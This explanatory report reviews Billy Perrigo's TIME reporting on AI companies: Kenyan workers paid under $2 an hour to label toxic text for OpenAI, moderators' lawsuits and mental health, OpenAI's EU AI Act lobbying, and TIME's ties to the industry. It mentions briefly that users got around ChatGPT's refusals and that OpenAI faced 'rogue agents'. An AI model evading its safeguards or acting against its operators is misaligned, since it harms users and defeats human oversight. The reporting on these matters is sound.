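# Billy Perrigo's TIME reporting on AI companies: labour, lobbying and safety pledges

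## Who Billy Perrigo is and what he has said about AI companies

Billy Perrigo is a correspondent in the London bureau of TIME, the American news magazine. He covers the technology industry, especially AI companies. He has investigated the use of Kenyan workers to label toxic text for OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. He has also written about OpenAI's lobbying over the European Union's AI Act, and reported that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, had dropped a central safety pledge. These stories rest on very different evidence, which affects what readers can safely conclude from each.

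### From Facebook's moderators to AI

Perrigo's reporting on AI companies grew out of his reporting on social media. In 2022 TIME published "Inside Facebook's African Sweatshop", his investigation of content moderators in Nairobi, who check what users post on a platform and remove what breaks its rules. They worked for Sama, an outsourcing firm with headquarters in San Francisco. The Orwell Foundation's page *Billy Perrigo* lists the investigation as "shortlisted" for that year's Orwell Prize, a British award for political writing. TIME's author page, also titled *Billy Perrigo*, calls it a "finalist", but this report uses the foundation's term because the foundation runs the prize. Neither claims that he won. The foundation also shortlisted his follow-up on a pay rise for the Kenyan moderators, a piece on WhatsApp moderators who alleged pay discrimination, and a Twitter thread.

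His reporting on Sama then led him to OpenAI. In an August 2023 *Q&A* with the Columbia Journalism Review (CJR), an American magazine about the press, Perrigo said he learned that OpenAI had been a Sama client only after the Facebook story came out. He had been playing with GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI language model, and sensed a boom coming. OpenAI released ChatGPT while he was still reporting, so his story about an obscure supplier also became one about a newly famous product.

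After that, Perrigo mostly covered AI. In February 2023 he and his colleague Andrew Chow wrote the story that first put generative AI on TIME's cover. In July he travelled to Karnataka, in India, for another cover story, on Karya, a startup that wants the rural poor to share in the AI boom. TIME's editor in chief, Sam Jacobs, mentions both stories in *How We Chose the TIME100 Most Influential People in AI* (Jacobs, 2023), his account of the magazine's first AI list. Perrigo also kept reporting on labour. In March 2026 he covered a study that found worse mental health among African content moderators than among their peers elsewhere. That year he also wrote about a data centre above the Arctic Circle, a food-assembly robot in London and Anthropic's fight with the Pentagon. A staff memo that TIME (2026) published on August 31 lists him as still covering AI from London, with Chow as his counterpart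 in Washington.

### Workers, records and executives

Perrigo's labour investigations depend on workers with little power who talk about their employers and pass on internal documents. For the Facebook story, he worked with the Signals Network, a group that protects whistleblowers. It put his main source, Daniel Motaung, in touch with a therapist, who diagnosed post-traumatic stress disorder. Perrigo gave anonymity to every other source who asked for it. He told CJR that non-disclosure agreements are widespread in this work and often have less legal force than employers would have people believe.

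Testimony of this kind can establish what the work was, what it paid and how it affected the people who did it. Perrigo admitted that he was slow to grasp how reading text, as opposed to watching videos, could traumatise anyone. He understood after a source explained how the material seeps into the brain over weeks and months, which he could not have learned from a contract. However, workers at a supplier are badly placed to know what the client's executives knew or intended, and a reader cannot question an anonymous source. A few dozen accounts from one office also cannot establish how common the conditions are across an industry. Perrigo was careful to say that Sama was only the one outsourcer "that we know of" doing this work for ChatGPT.

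For the lobbying story, TIME used freedom of information requests, which are formal demands that a public body hand over documents it holds. A paper that a company sent to officials is a dated record, in the company's own words, of what it asked for, so the company can hardly dispute it. But the requests only produce what is in the public body's files, which contain no trace of telephone calls. And if lawmakers later do what a company wanted, the paper alone is not proof that they did it because the company asked.

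Interviews with executives fill some of that gap, since they are often the only way to learn why a company changed course. They can also produce news, as with the Anthropic pledge. But the company decides which reporters get access and when, and an executive's account of their own motives is very hard to check. A reporter who wants a second interview also has some reason to ask easier questions in the first.

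### The 2023 interview: incentives over intent

By the time Perrigo spoke to CJR, he had spent well over a year documenting harm to people who worked indirectly for Facebook and OpenAI. But he did not think that most people at Facebook, or anyone at OpenAI, were acting out of malice. In many cases, he said, "incentives matter more than intent". He thought it was worth asking what incentives bind the leaders of AI companies and what structures they have set up to prevent harm.

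Perrigo credited OpenAI and its competitors with learning many lessons that social media companies ignored in their first ten years, and said OpenAI "was right to try and build those protections into the chatbot". His complaint was about how Sama had handled the work. Together, the remarks are a fair example of his point about incentives, since OpenAI had a good aim but met it through a cheap supplier whose staff suffered for it.

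When the interviewer suggested that this kind of outsourcing was a new form of colonialism, Perrigo would not go that far, but he said it benefits from historical inequities and concentrates wealth more than it spreads it. OpenAI had recently published research in which GPT-4 moderated content roughly as well as a person. Perrigo said that if the result held up, it was good news in one sense, but the moderators would lose their jobs and gain nothing from the invention. He had seen no good evidence that language models made disinformation easier to distribute, and he still considered social media the main channel for it.

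Perrigo's "no malice" view is an impression, and partly a second-hand one. The interviewer had quoted a TIME article on Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Perrigo pointed out that a colleague, Edward Felsenthal, had interviewed Altman for it. The claim about incentives is stronger because it does not depend on knowing an executive's motives.

### Newsletter and essays

Perrigo has since written more openly in his own voice. "Don't Look Up", the February 13, 2025 issue of *Billy's Newsletter*, is an opinion piece criticizing the AI Action Summit in Paris. Its subtitle offers notes from the "inaccurately-named" summit. The title comes from a film about a world that ignores a coming catastrophe because economic and political interests take precedence, according to a summary by Vincent Ginis, a professor at the Brussels university VUB. Applied to Paris, the title implies that governments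 met to talk about AI but did not act on the danger. Many people thought so that week. Ginis made the same comparison, and on the opening day Axios (2025) reported growing concern that little concrete action would follow.

*A Tale of Two Anthropics*, which TIME published on May 22, 2026, is a first-person essay that mixes reporting with opinion. It came out of a week in which Anthropic spoke to two audiences in England. In London, the company held its first dedicated developer event in Europe and showed new features to an oversubscribed hall, according to Nolan's (2026) Fortune article *Anthropic lands in London*. In Oxford, its co-founder Jack Clark said in a lecture that there was a "non-zero chance" that AI kills everyone, and warned that commercial and geopolitical competition made a slowdown unlikely.

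Perrigo found nothing nefarious in this. He wrote that all companies tailor their messages, and that Anthropic had been open about risks on which others stayed silent. The contrast still gave him "a profound sense of whiplash". He saw Anthropic as a company with a credible claim to hold perhaps the most powerful technology of all time, but also as a normal software company that depends on "fickle developers in hoodies and jeans". If Clark is right, machines will soon replace those developers, and Perrigo suggested that this may be why nobody mentioned Clark's predictions in the keynote speeches. The contrast between the two messages is on the record, but he presents the motive as a guess. He had made recognisably the same argument to CJR three years earlier, and here he applies it to a particular company in a particular week.

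"Can the Cold War Teach Us How to Slow Down AI?", from June 23, 2026, is closer to analysis. Anthropic had just said that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development", as Semafor reported. Perrigo writes that no one in AI trusts their rivals to slow down, so everyone races ahead. He proposes that new technology could help break this deadlock by letting each side verify what the other is doing. In the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union accepted limits on weapons partly because each could check on the other. The argument therefore depends on whether the verification tools work, and a forbidden training run may be harder for an inspector to identify than a missile silo because it may look from outside much like any other work in a data centre.

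### The TIME100 AI lists

Since July 2026, Perrigo has written several short profiles for the TIME100 AI, the magazine's annual list of the 100 people it judges most influential in artificial intelligence. One of these, *Jack Clark* (2026), describes Clark's new job as head of the Anthropic Institute, a new arm of Anthropic meant to share the company's knowledge with the outside world. It also reports Clark's public prediction that "recursive self-improvement", in which AI development speeds up without human involvement, could be two years away.

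Perrigo writes entries for the TIME100 AI list, which other TIME editors lead. Executive editor Naina Bajekal oversaw the first edition, in 2023. TIME's editors and reporters spent months gathering recommendations from dozens of sources, cut hundreds of nominations to 100 and interviewed nearly everyone left, according to Jacobs. Emma Barker and Ayesha Javed led the 2024 selection, for which the staff consulted people on the previous list as well as their sources. TIME (2024) reported that 91 of the 100 names were new. Javed was lead editor in 2025, when TIME credited Perrigo as one of 11 reporters. She also led the 2026 list, the fourth edition according to Jacobs (2026) in *How We Chose the 2026 TIME100 AI*, and Perrigo was one of its 17 reporters.

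TIME has tended to assign him profiles of the industry's leaders. In 2023 he profiled Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and, with Will Henshall, the Anthropic founders Dario and Daniela Amodei. That year he also profiled the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang, Karya's chief executive Manu Chopra, and Ian Hogarth, who chaired the British government's AI taskforce. In 2025 he wrote the entries on Altman and Dario Amodei again, along with those on Mike Krieger of Anthropic, Matthew Prince of the internet company Cloudflare and Alex Blania, whose company makes an eye-scanning device to prove that a user is human. His entries in TIME's *The 100 Most Influential People in AI 2026* (2026) include those on Elon Musk, the Amodeis, Jeff Bezos, Larry Ellison and Josh Payne, who heads the firm behind the Arctic data centre that Perrigo had visited for a feature in June. Most of his subjects on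 that list are executives or investors, but he also wrote about Arvind Raman, the acting head of the American government's AI standards centre.

An essay in the newsletter The State of AI (2026) makes the good objection that when editors ask prominent people for names, they are partly measuring whom the field would like to see recognised rather than who is changing it. It also praises the reporting in the entries, and is right to treat that separately, because a profile by Perrigo can be informative even if the ranking around it is unreliable.

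### Owners, partners and sponsors

TIME has financial ties to the industry it covers. Its owner and co-chair, Marc Benioff, is also chief executive of Salesforce, a business-software company that is an investor in Anthropic. Perrigo's profile of Clark ends with a disclosure of these ties but doesn't give the size of the stake. In 2023, Jacobs told readers that Benioff, his wife Lynne and Salesforce had investments in AI companies, and that TIME disclosed them where relevant.

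In June 2024, TIME and OpenAI announced a multi-year deal that lets OpenAI use TIME's journalism in its products. When TIME published its second AI list that September, it acknowledged only that media companies "like TIME" were partnering with leading AI companies. It did not name OpenAI as one of its partners, even though the same article discussed OpenAI's safety troubles at some length.

The lists also bring in revenue. Deloitte, Booking.com and Cognizant sponsored the 2026 edition, and The State of AI describes a calendar of dinners and forums whose guests come from the list. Cognizant's chief executive had been on the list the year before, and Salesforce's AI executives appeared in 2023 and 2025, in entries that other reporters wrote. The State of AI reports no sign that sponsors influence who is listed, and no evidence has come out that they do.

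TIME has nonetheless published critical stories about AI companies. Perrigo's two best-known stories on OpenAI, about the Kenyan workers and the lobbying, appeared in 2023, before the content deal, so they cannot show whether the deal softened the magazine's coverage. Later coverage is a better test. In August 2026 TIME ran a cover story on OpenAI, based on what it called "unprecedented access", that described a company losing executives and dealing with rogue agents and a public backlash. Perrigo also broke the news of Anthropic's abandoned pledge and wrote the May essay about the company, even though the firm of TIME's owner holds shares in it. Access has not kept awkward subjects out of his interviews either. When he circulated his April 2025 interview with Hassabis, he put the sale of DeepMind's technology to the Israeli military in the subtitle. Ownership has plainly not stopped critical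 stories from appearing, but nobody outside the newsroom can tell from the published work whether it affects which stories TIME assigns.

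## The Kenyan workers who labelled toxic text for ChatGPT

### Daniel Motaung and the Facebook moderators

Perrigo found ChatGPT's data labellers through his reporting on Facebook's moderators. In early 2019 Sama won a contract to moderate Facebook for Sub-Saharan Africa, and it recruited young people from across the continent to do the work in Nairobi. One was Daniel Motaung, a 27-year-old South African graduate who had answered an advertisement for Zulu speakers. Perrigo reported in *Inside Facebook's African Sweatshop* (2022) that Motaung expected to remove false information, and that Sama told him what he would be looking at only after he had moved to Kenya and signed a non-disclosure agreement.

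Moderators had about 50 seconds to decide on each item, however long the video, which comes to nearly 580 items in eight hours. Payslips showed that Kenyan staff earned about $1.46 an hour after tax. Foreign staff, who received a relocation bonus, earned about $2.20 after tax. One moderator said that Sama's managers enforced the targets because they feared disappointing Facebook, which fits Perrigo's later view that incentives matter more than intent.

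In July 2019 more than 100 moderators joined a WhatsApp group to discuss their conditions. Motaung drafted a petition that asked Sama to double everyone's pay and threatened a strike within seven days. Sama flew in two executives from San Francisco, suspended Motaung and then fired him. The dismissal letter accused him of bullying colleagues and putting the relationship with Facebook at "great risk". Three participants told TIME that one of the executives made them choose between the group and their jobs. Motaung had been preparing the papers to register a union, but the effort collapsed after his dismissal.

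Sama denied that any strike or labour action had taken place, and said it had dismissed three employees for breaking workplace rules. Facebook's parent company, Meta, said it required its contractors to provide industry-leading pay and support, and had them audited. TIME later corrected details about Covid vaccines and home-office furniture, but the corrections did not affect the main findings. Perrigo had interviewed more than a dozen current and former employees and read hundreds of pages of emails, payslips and contracts, so the pay and the dismissal are well documented, but the only evidence for the alleged threats is testimony.

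### How labelled text trains a filter

OpenAI needed labelled text because GPT-3, which had learned from hundreds of billions of words scraped from the internet, reproduced some of the abuse in them. *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023) reports that even a team of hundreds would have needed decades to clean that text by hand. OpenAI therefore borrowed a method from social media companies. People label a sample small enough to read, and a second AI system, the detector, learns from it to recognise similar material elsewhere.

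A worker reads a passage and records whether it contains, say, violence. At Sama, more senior labellers called quality analysts then checked the work. The detector receives the passage without the label and produces a probability, p, that it is violent. Under the usual training rule, the error is −log p if the worker's answer was yes and −log(1 − p) if it was no. For a passage that the worker marked as violent, a detector that gives p = 0.9 has an error of about 0.1, while one that gives p = 0.1 has an error of about 2.3, so confident mistakes produce the largest errors. Software adjusts the detector's internal numbers slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over thousands of passages. Developers test the result on labelled passages that they held back from training.

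Developers can use the finished detector to score a chatbot's replies and block any that exceed a chosen threshold before the user sees them. Lowering the threshold blocks more abuse but also more harmless text, such as medical advice. Developers can also use the detector to remove high-scoring text from a future model's training data. OpenAI confirmed that the Kenyan workers had contributed to both uses.

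The detector learns what counts as toxic from examples that people have labelled, and the right label is not always clear. In March 2022 one worker asked OpenAI's researchers how to label a sexual story in which a character's consent was ambiguous. The document TIME saw contains no answer, and OpenAI declined to comment.

### The contracts and the working conditions

Starting in November 2021, OpenAI sent Sama tens of thousands of passages, many of them graphic descriptions of abuse, violence and self-harm. Perrigo reviewed hundreds of pages of internal Sama and OpenAI documents, including payslips, and interviewed four of the workers, who all spoke anonymously. The documents showed three contracts worth about $200,000 in total. Sama divided about three dozen workers into three teams, one each for sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour for the work, and the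 workers took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour.

All four workers said the job had scarred them mentally. They were entitled to see counsellors but said the sessions were unhelpful, and rare because of pressure to produce more. Two said Sama offered them only group sessions, and one said managers repeatedly refused requests for individual ones. Sama called this incorrect and said licensed therapists were available at any time, individually or in groups. OpenAI said it had understood that Sama offered one-to-one counselling, let workers opt out without penalty and limited their exposure to explicit material.

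Sama's account and the workers' conflict less than they appear to, since people can have a right to counselling but no time to use it. A former counsellor on the Facebook contract had described a similar problem, saying that managers refused moderators' requests for breaks because of productivity. OpenAI did not make clear in its reply whether it had ever checked that its understanding was correct.

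### The disputed figures

Sama also contested the workload and the pay.

| | Workers and documents | Sama |
|---|---|---|
| Passages per nine-hour shift | 150 to 250 | 70 |
| Time per passage | 2.2 to 3.6 minutes | 7.7 minutes |
| Hourly pay after tax | $1.32 to $2 | $1.46 to $3.74 |

The passages ran from about 100 words to well over 1,000. At an ordinary reading speed of 250 words a minute, a 1,000-word passage takes four minutes, so a worker could read 250 passages in a shift only if most were short. Sama's figure would leave time to read even the long ones. Three workers gave the higher numbers, but TIME did not cite a document that set a quota. OpenAI said it had issued no productivity targets, so any target would have come from Sama. Sama and the workers may have been describing different things, such as a formal minimum and the pace managers wanted.

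Perrigo's evidence on pay is better than Sama's. The most junior labellers, who made up most of the teams, had a basic salary of 21,000 Kenyan shillings ($170) a month. They also received about $70 a month because of the explicit material, and commission for speed and accuracy. After tax this came to between $1.32 and $1.44 an hour, and only quality analysts could reach $2. Sama gave a range of $1.46 to $3.74, which is only 14 cents higher at the lower end. It would not say which jobs paid close to $3.74, so its range does not refute Perrigo's figures for junior staff.

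Sama said that the $12.50 hourly fee covered all its costs, including infrastructure, benefits and the salaries of analysts and team leaders. This is a reasonable reply to the assumption that the company kept the difference as profit, and outsiders cannot work out its margin without seeing its accounts. Still, doubling the lowest take-home pay of $1.32 an hour would have taken only about a tenth of the fee, before tax.

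### Whether the pay was fair by Kenyan standards

Sama's defenders can argue that salaries in Nairobi shouldn't be judged by San Francisco standards. The company's founder, Leila Janah, told the BBC in 2018 that paying substantially more would distort local labour markets. A 2021 study by three researchers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found that average pay at Sama, including benefits, was about 2.5 times the Kenyan minimum wage.

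That average is a poor guide to what the junior labellers on OpenAI's contracts earned. They took home $1.32 to $1.44 an hour after tax. Kenya has no universal minimum wage, but the minimum for a receptionist in Nairobi at the time was $1.52 an hour. Legal minimums normally refer to pay before tax, so the real gap was probably smaller, and there may have been none.

The objection has some force as a point about wages, but it does not justify the whole arrangement, because a receptionist does not spend nine hours a day reading about abuse. Sama paid workers an extra $70 a month for doing so, or less than 40 cents an hour over a 45-hour week. A salary that is normal for a city can also leave workers to bear the cost of an injury they got at work. Many of the Facebook moderators, on similar pay, told Perrigo that they could not afford the care they needed even to get a diagnosis. In the United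 States, by contrast, Facebook had paid $52 million in 2020 to fund treatment for some of its moderators after they sued.

### The image project and the early end of the contracts

In February 2022, Sama began a separate pilot for OpenAI, collecting sexual and violent images, some of them illegal under American law. The project appears to have been unrelated to ChatGPT. A billing document shows that Sama delivered 1,400 images for $787.50, about 56 cents each, and lists some of them under OpenAI's internal code for child sexual abuse.

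Sama said that its agreement had not mentioned illegal content and that OpenAI added those instructions after the work began. Sama said it ended the pilot at once and dismissed the employees who had failed to vet the request. OpenAI blamed a miscommunication and said it had never wanted such material. It first confirmed that the batch included images in the child-abuse category, then said that it had not opened the files and could not confirm this.

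Within weeks Sama cancelled all its work for OpenAI, eight months early, and cited the image request as the reason. Four employees said their managers attributed the decision to TIME's Facebook investigation, published on February 14. Three days later Sama's chief executive, Wendy Gonzalez, told senior colleagues that the company would wind down the OpenAI work. She gave no reason in the line TIME quoted from her message. The timing fits both explanations, and both may well be true.

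After the decision, Sama moved most of the labellers to other work without the $70 bonus, which had made up more than a quarter of their combined basic salary and bonus. Others lost their jobs. One worker recalled telling the company that the work was "a way to provide for our families". If the employees are right about the cause of the decision, Perrigo's first story contributed to these workers' loss of income, a possibility he reported himself.

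### What followed in Kenya

The most direct gain TIME has credited to Perrigo's reporting is a pay rise for Facebook's moderators in Kenya, which TIME said in a headline came "following TIME investigation". Other changes are harder to attribute to his work. On January 10, 2023, Sama announced that it would stop all content moderation and let its $3.9 million Facebook contract lapse, with the loss of about 200 jobs. It described this as a strategic move towards labelling images for computer vision. TIME published the OpenAI story eight days later, so its publication cannot have caused the decision, though the Facebook story may have contributed.

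In May 2022 Motaung sued Meta and Sama in Nairobi, alleging human trafficking, union busting, forced labour and breaches of the Kenyan constitution (MediaWell, *Meta accused of human trafficking and union busting in Kenya*). The introduction to CJR's interview with Perrigo, *Uncovering the labor exploitation that powers AI* (2023), credits his investigation with having "led to" the lawsuit and to a vote to unionise. This slightly overstates its role, because Foxglove, a legal group in London, had told Sama before TIME published that it was preparing action over Motaung's dismissal. The publicity probably brought Motaung allies, however. When Meta sought a gag order against him, more than 80 rights groups, activists and technology figures signed an open letter in protest (Perrigo, 2022, *Human Rights Groups Call on Facebook to Drop 'Racist' Attempt*).

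Moderators who were losing their jobs as Sama closed the Facebook operation brought a larger case in 2023. Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no authority over it, but in September 2024 the Court of Appeal ruled that it could be sued there. Further claims have followed. In *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*, Muthoni reports one averaging 120 million shillings per person. Meta moved its African moderation to Ghana after the Kenyan lawsuits. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2025) found even worse conditions there, so the legal pressure that exposed the harm may also have moved some of it.

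In late 2026, The Oversight Lab, an African human rights organisation, was still calling for payments to workers, investigations of the companies and stricter rules for outsourcing, Ngugi (2026) reports in *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health*. A separate case, over claims that Facebook's algorithms amplified hatred during Ethiopia's civil war, was due back in Kenya's High Court that month. Gathimba (2026) argues in *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* that the government, eager for outsourcing jobs, has in effect sided with Meta. Those jobs are easily lost, and Capital FM reports in *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026) that Sama tried and failed in April to keep other work from Meta.

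Workers have had more success in organising. More than 150 moderators formed the African Content Moderators Union in 2023, which Mathenge, in *Data Workers Organizing*, traces to conditions at Sama. Hellerstein reported in *In Nairobi's Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech* (2023) that people who had worked on ChatGPT joined moderators for Meta and TikTok in pressing the companies for change. In July 2023 some of the former ChatGPT labellers also petitioned Kenya's parliament to investigate the work. A newer group, the Data Labelers Association, campaigns for better pay and mental health care and against harsh non-disclosure agreements, according to 404 Media's *AI Is African Intelligence*. Perrigo's stories gave these campaigns evidence and an audience, but Motaung had tried to found a union more than two years before the first story appeared.

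*COTU hails landmark court ruling protecting outsourced workers*, by Omelo and Nyarianya, describes a Kenyan judgment that outsourced workers may join unions and benefit from collective agreements. The judgment was the closest thing to a change in the law. It addresses a weakness that Motaung's dismissal had exposed, but there is no sign that Perrigo's reporting influenced it.

### The 2026 study of moderators' mental health

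*Beyond Content Exposure* (Abdelkadir, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is very probably the study that Perrigo covered that March. The researchers surveyed 134 people from 12 African countries: 78 current or former TikTok moderators, 49 former Meta moderators and seven others. They then interviewed 15 of the 134.

The survey included a standard ten-question measure of psychological distress, on which a score above 20 indicates at least moderate-to-severe distress. The African moderators averaged 21.9. The 160 moderators in an earlier survey across Asia, Europe and the Americas averaged 10.7, close to the general population's 9.9. Of the African group, 55% fell into the two most serious categories. Former TikTok moderators scored worse than current ones, 21.1 against 17.2.

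More frequent exposure to disturbing material was associated with greater distress. Unemployment was also associated with greater distress among former moderators, which suggests that losing the job can add to the harm of doing it. In interviews, moderators also blamed misleading job advertisements, expired work permits and non-disclosure agreements that kept them from talking about what they had seen. Several of these complaints closely match what Sama's staff told Perrigo four years earlier.

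The researchers recruited through moderators' own online groups, where people with grievances may be more likely to respond, and this weakens the comparison between regions. A single survey also cannot show how anyone felt before taking the job. Among Meta's moderators, 78% were in the two most serious categories, compared with 47% of TikTok's, but the difference almost disappeared once Abdelkadir and colleagues allowed for other factors, including that every Meta respondent had already left the work.

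The evidence of harm is stronger for some of the people in the Kenyan litigation. In December 2024 the Guardian reported that doctors had diagnosed severe post-traumatic stress disorder in more than 140 former Facebook moderators. No comparable examination of the three dozen people who labelled text for OpenAI has come to light. The evidence of harm to them is their own accounts to Perrigo and later reporters. Perrigo told CJR that the workers' accounts include depression and broken marriages.

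## OpenAI's lobbying on the EU AI Act

Five months after his story about the Kenyan workers, Perrigo published a second investigation of OpenAI, this one based on official records. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) reported that the company had privately asked European officials in 2022 to weaken parts of the EU AI Act. The story came out on June 20, 2023, just after Sam Altman had spent a month touring world capitals and calling for AI regulation.

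### Who should carry the duties

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the Act in April 2021. The draft classified AI systems by their use. A tool for screening job applications, for example, would be high-risk and subject to requirements such as traceability and human oversight. *General Purpose AI systems in the AI Act* (2023) traces this approach to a Commission policy paper of February 2020, which based risk on the sector and the intended use. The approach fit GPT-3 poorly, because one customer might use it to write poems and another to rank job applicants. Helen Toner, then a member of OpenAI's board, told Perrigo that such models "don't have an inherent use case".

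Lawmakers had to decide whether a general-purpose AI system should count as high-risk by default, or only when someone used it for a high-risk purpose. Under the second option, most of the duties would fall on the company that built, say, a recruitment tool on top of GPT-3.

Two months before the OpenAI story, Perrigo (2023) set out both sides' arguments in *Big Tech Is Already Lobbying to Water Down Europe's AI Rules*. Google told commissioners' offices in the summer of 2022 that general-purpose systems were "purpose neutral" and therefore not high-risk in themselves. Microsoft and its co-signatories argued in an industry letter that a provider cannot foresee everything its customers will build. Opponents replied that only the developer knows how a model was trained and can change it. More than 50 institutions and experts signed an open letter against exempting general-purpose systems. One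 of them, Meredith Whittaker of the Signal Foundation, said an exemption would spare the industry's central companies from scrutiny.

An exemption could also have hurt smaller businesses. The Future of Life Institute's *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022) relayed a warning from ALLAI, a group that promotes responsible AI, that users would be left to make somebody else's system comply, which might be impossible for a startup. Each side had a point, since the developer cannot see how customers use the model and customers cannot see how the developer trained it. Mozilla's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022), a briefing from the maker of the Firefox browser, sensibly concluded that the two should share the duties.

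### The meetings and the White Paper

Three OpenAI employees met Commission officials in Brussels for the first time in June 2022. TIME obtained the Commission's record of the meeting through a freedom of information request. According to the record, OpenAI wanted to know how it could help, and worried that the Act would treat general-purpose systems as high-risk by default.

Officials concluded from this that OpenAI, like other big technology companies, feared "overregulation", an anonymous Commission source with direct knowledge of the contacts told Perrigo. The source also said that OpenAI's staff described their efforts to limit risks, but never explicitly asked for lighter rules or explained what good rules would look like. This part of the story depends on one person's account, though it is hardly damning and in some respects favours OpenAI.

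In September 2022, two months before it released ChatGPT, OpenAI sent a seven-page White Paper to officials at the Commission and at the Council, which represents the governments of the member states. The White Paper discussed GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E. TIME published it in full. Perrigo says his documents as a group came from freedom of information requests to the Commission, and a copy of the White Paper carries a Commission filing reference from May 2023.

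Through a freedom of information request, TIME also obtained the Commission's record of a meeting on March 31, 2023, where OpenAI demonstrated ChatGPT's safety features. An employee stressed the importance of "learning by operating", the company's phrase for releasing a model and adjusting it as people use it. OpenAI also told officials that it could instruct the model to refuse requests for dangerous information. Perrigo pointed out that users had found ways around such refusals. He quoted no request from this meeting for a change in the law, so the evidence that OpenAI sought weaker rules comes from 2022.

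### What OpenAI asked for and what Parliament approved

Perrigo compared the White Paper with the text that the European Parliament approved on June 14, 2023. He wrongly called Parliament's version the "final text", though he mentioned that negotiations were still to come. It was Parliament's position for negotiations with the Council and could still change substantially. Members adopted it by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, and sent the matter back to committee for those talks, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* summary.

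A Council draft from June 2022 exempted providers from the high-risk label if they ruled out high-risk uses in their instructions, unless they had good reason to expect misuse. OpenAI objected that this would reward companies for not looking for misuse, which is a fair criticism of the drafting. It proposed exempting any provider that ruled out high-risk uses, periodically assessed the possibility of misuse and took reasonable measures against it.

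The text adopted by the European Parliament (2023) did not classify general-purpose AI as high-risk by default, but it created separate duties for providers of "foundation models", meaning models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. Providers would have to reduce foreseeable risks, examine their data for bias, test and document the model, and register it in an EU database. Makers of generative AI would also have to guard against illegal output and publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training. Perrigo described this as a "smaller handful" of requirements, which is accurate relative to the high-risk rules but understates a list of seven general duties and three more for generative AI. OpenAI told him that it had supported the new category.

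In April 2022, a draft report for two parliamentary committees proposed adding systems to the high-risk list if they produced text that could falsely pass as human writing, or certain kinds of deepfake. Under the wording that OpenAI quoted, almost any fluent language model would have qualified. OpenAI asked lawmakers to drop the clause and rely on the Act's existing duty to tell people when content is artificial. Parliament's text did both, making this the closest match between OpenAI's requests and the text.

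The provider of a high-risk system must repeat its conformity assessment, the formal check against the Act's requirements, after any "substantial modification". OpenAI wanted an exception for changes that improve safety and that the provider does not expect to harm anyone. If harm did appear, the provider would have to undo the change and have it assessed. OpenAI gave the example of a system that needs frequent updates as hate speech evolves.

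Parliament instead exempted changes that the provider had foreseen or planned in its first risk assessment. A regular update to a hate-speech filter might qualify, but an urgent repair of an unforeseen flaw might still need a new assessment. OpenAI therefore got part of what it wanted, though the rule affected its customers more than OpenAI itself. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the assessments might not apply to a general-purpose provider at all.

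OpenAI agreed that systems used to make hiring decisions should be classed as high-risk. But it wanted to exempt tools that help a person draft a job description or exam questions, and proposed limiting the high-risk categories in education and employment to uses that materially affect someone's prospects.

Parliament adopted a broader filter, under which a use on the list would be high-risk only if it posed a significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. A provider claiming the exemption would have to notify the authorities, who would have three months to object. The provider could be fined for claiming it wrongly. Parliament also replaced "advertising vacancies" with "placing targeted job advertisements", which seems to leave out the drafting of job descriptions. However, it kept the wording about assessing students almost unchanged and added two high-risk uses in education,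 including detecting cheating in exams.

OpenAI also asked for a fast procedure to add newly discovered dangers to the high-risk list and remove uses that had proved safe. Its support for additions suggests that it was not seeking only weaker rules. Parliament gave the Commission power to do both, but this is not evidence of OpenAI's influence, because the company was supporting proposals that others had already made.

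### Whether the lobbying worked

Perrigo wrote that the effort "appears to have been a success". Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a network of campaign groups, read the White Paper for him and concluded, "They got what they asked for." Her conclusion is right about realistic content and the default label, but it overstates the success of OpenAI's lobbyists on the rest.

It is harder to show that Parliament acted because OpenAI had asked. Google and Microsoft, which had more lobbying power in Brussels, wanted the same outcome on the default label, as did the American government. Open Future's *US government AI Act non-paper argues against obligations on GPAI providers* (October 2022) reported that the American government had told the EU that risk-management duties for every general-purpose provider would be "very burdensome" and sometimes impossible. Lawmakers would have heard OpenAI's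 main argument many times even if OpenAI had not lobbied them.

OpenAI sent the White Paper to the Commission and the Council, but Parliament wrote the June text, and Perrigo's story contains no document showing that the paper reached the members who drafted it. Parliament also adopted none of the replacement clauses that OpenAI had written. Had it done so, that would have been much stronger evidence of OpenAI's influence. Lawmakers can accept an argument without copying its wording, however, and OpenAI may have put its case to them directly.

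ChatGPT probably changed the Act more than the White Paper did. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024), in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, write that ChatGPT's popularity surprised EU legislators. In February 2023, Corporate Europe Observatory complained in *The lobbying ghost in the machine* that Parliament and the Council had both put off the question of general-purpose AI. Four months later, Parliament approved an article of duties for developers of general-purpose AI, although Microsoft and its co-signatories had written in their letter that the Act needed no specific section on the subject.

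The evidence shows at most that OpenAI joined a successful campaign against the default label. How much OpenAI contributed to its success is unknown, and only the drafters' papers or testimony could show that.

### Public support and private objections

OpenAI replied that it had written the White Paper "at the request of policymakers", and that both the Act and its own public statements had since changed. The claim about the request is plausible, given the Commission source's complaint that OpenAI had not explained what good regulation would look like. But asking for lighter duties in a paper that policymakers requested is still lobbying.

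Daniel Leufer of Access Now, a digital rights group, summed up OpenAI's position as "trust us to self-regulate". He found it odd that a company would boast of its safety measures and then object when lawmakers proposed making them a legal minimum. This is a good criticism of the passage in which OpenAI called its approach "industry-leading" and then worried about the high-risk label. It is less fair to the White Paper as a whole, because the exemption OpenAI drafted would have made misuse assessments a legal condition, though a soft one that left providers a lot of room to decide what was "reasonable".

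Chander went further and said that OpenAI had used talk of public benefit to mask its financial interest. OpenAI clearly had a financial interest, but a policy paper cannot show whether that was the company's real reason for lobbying.

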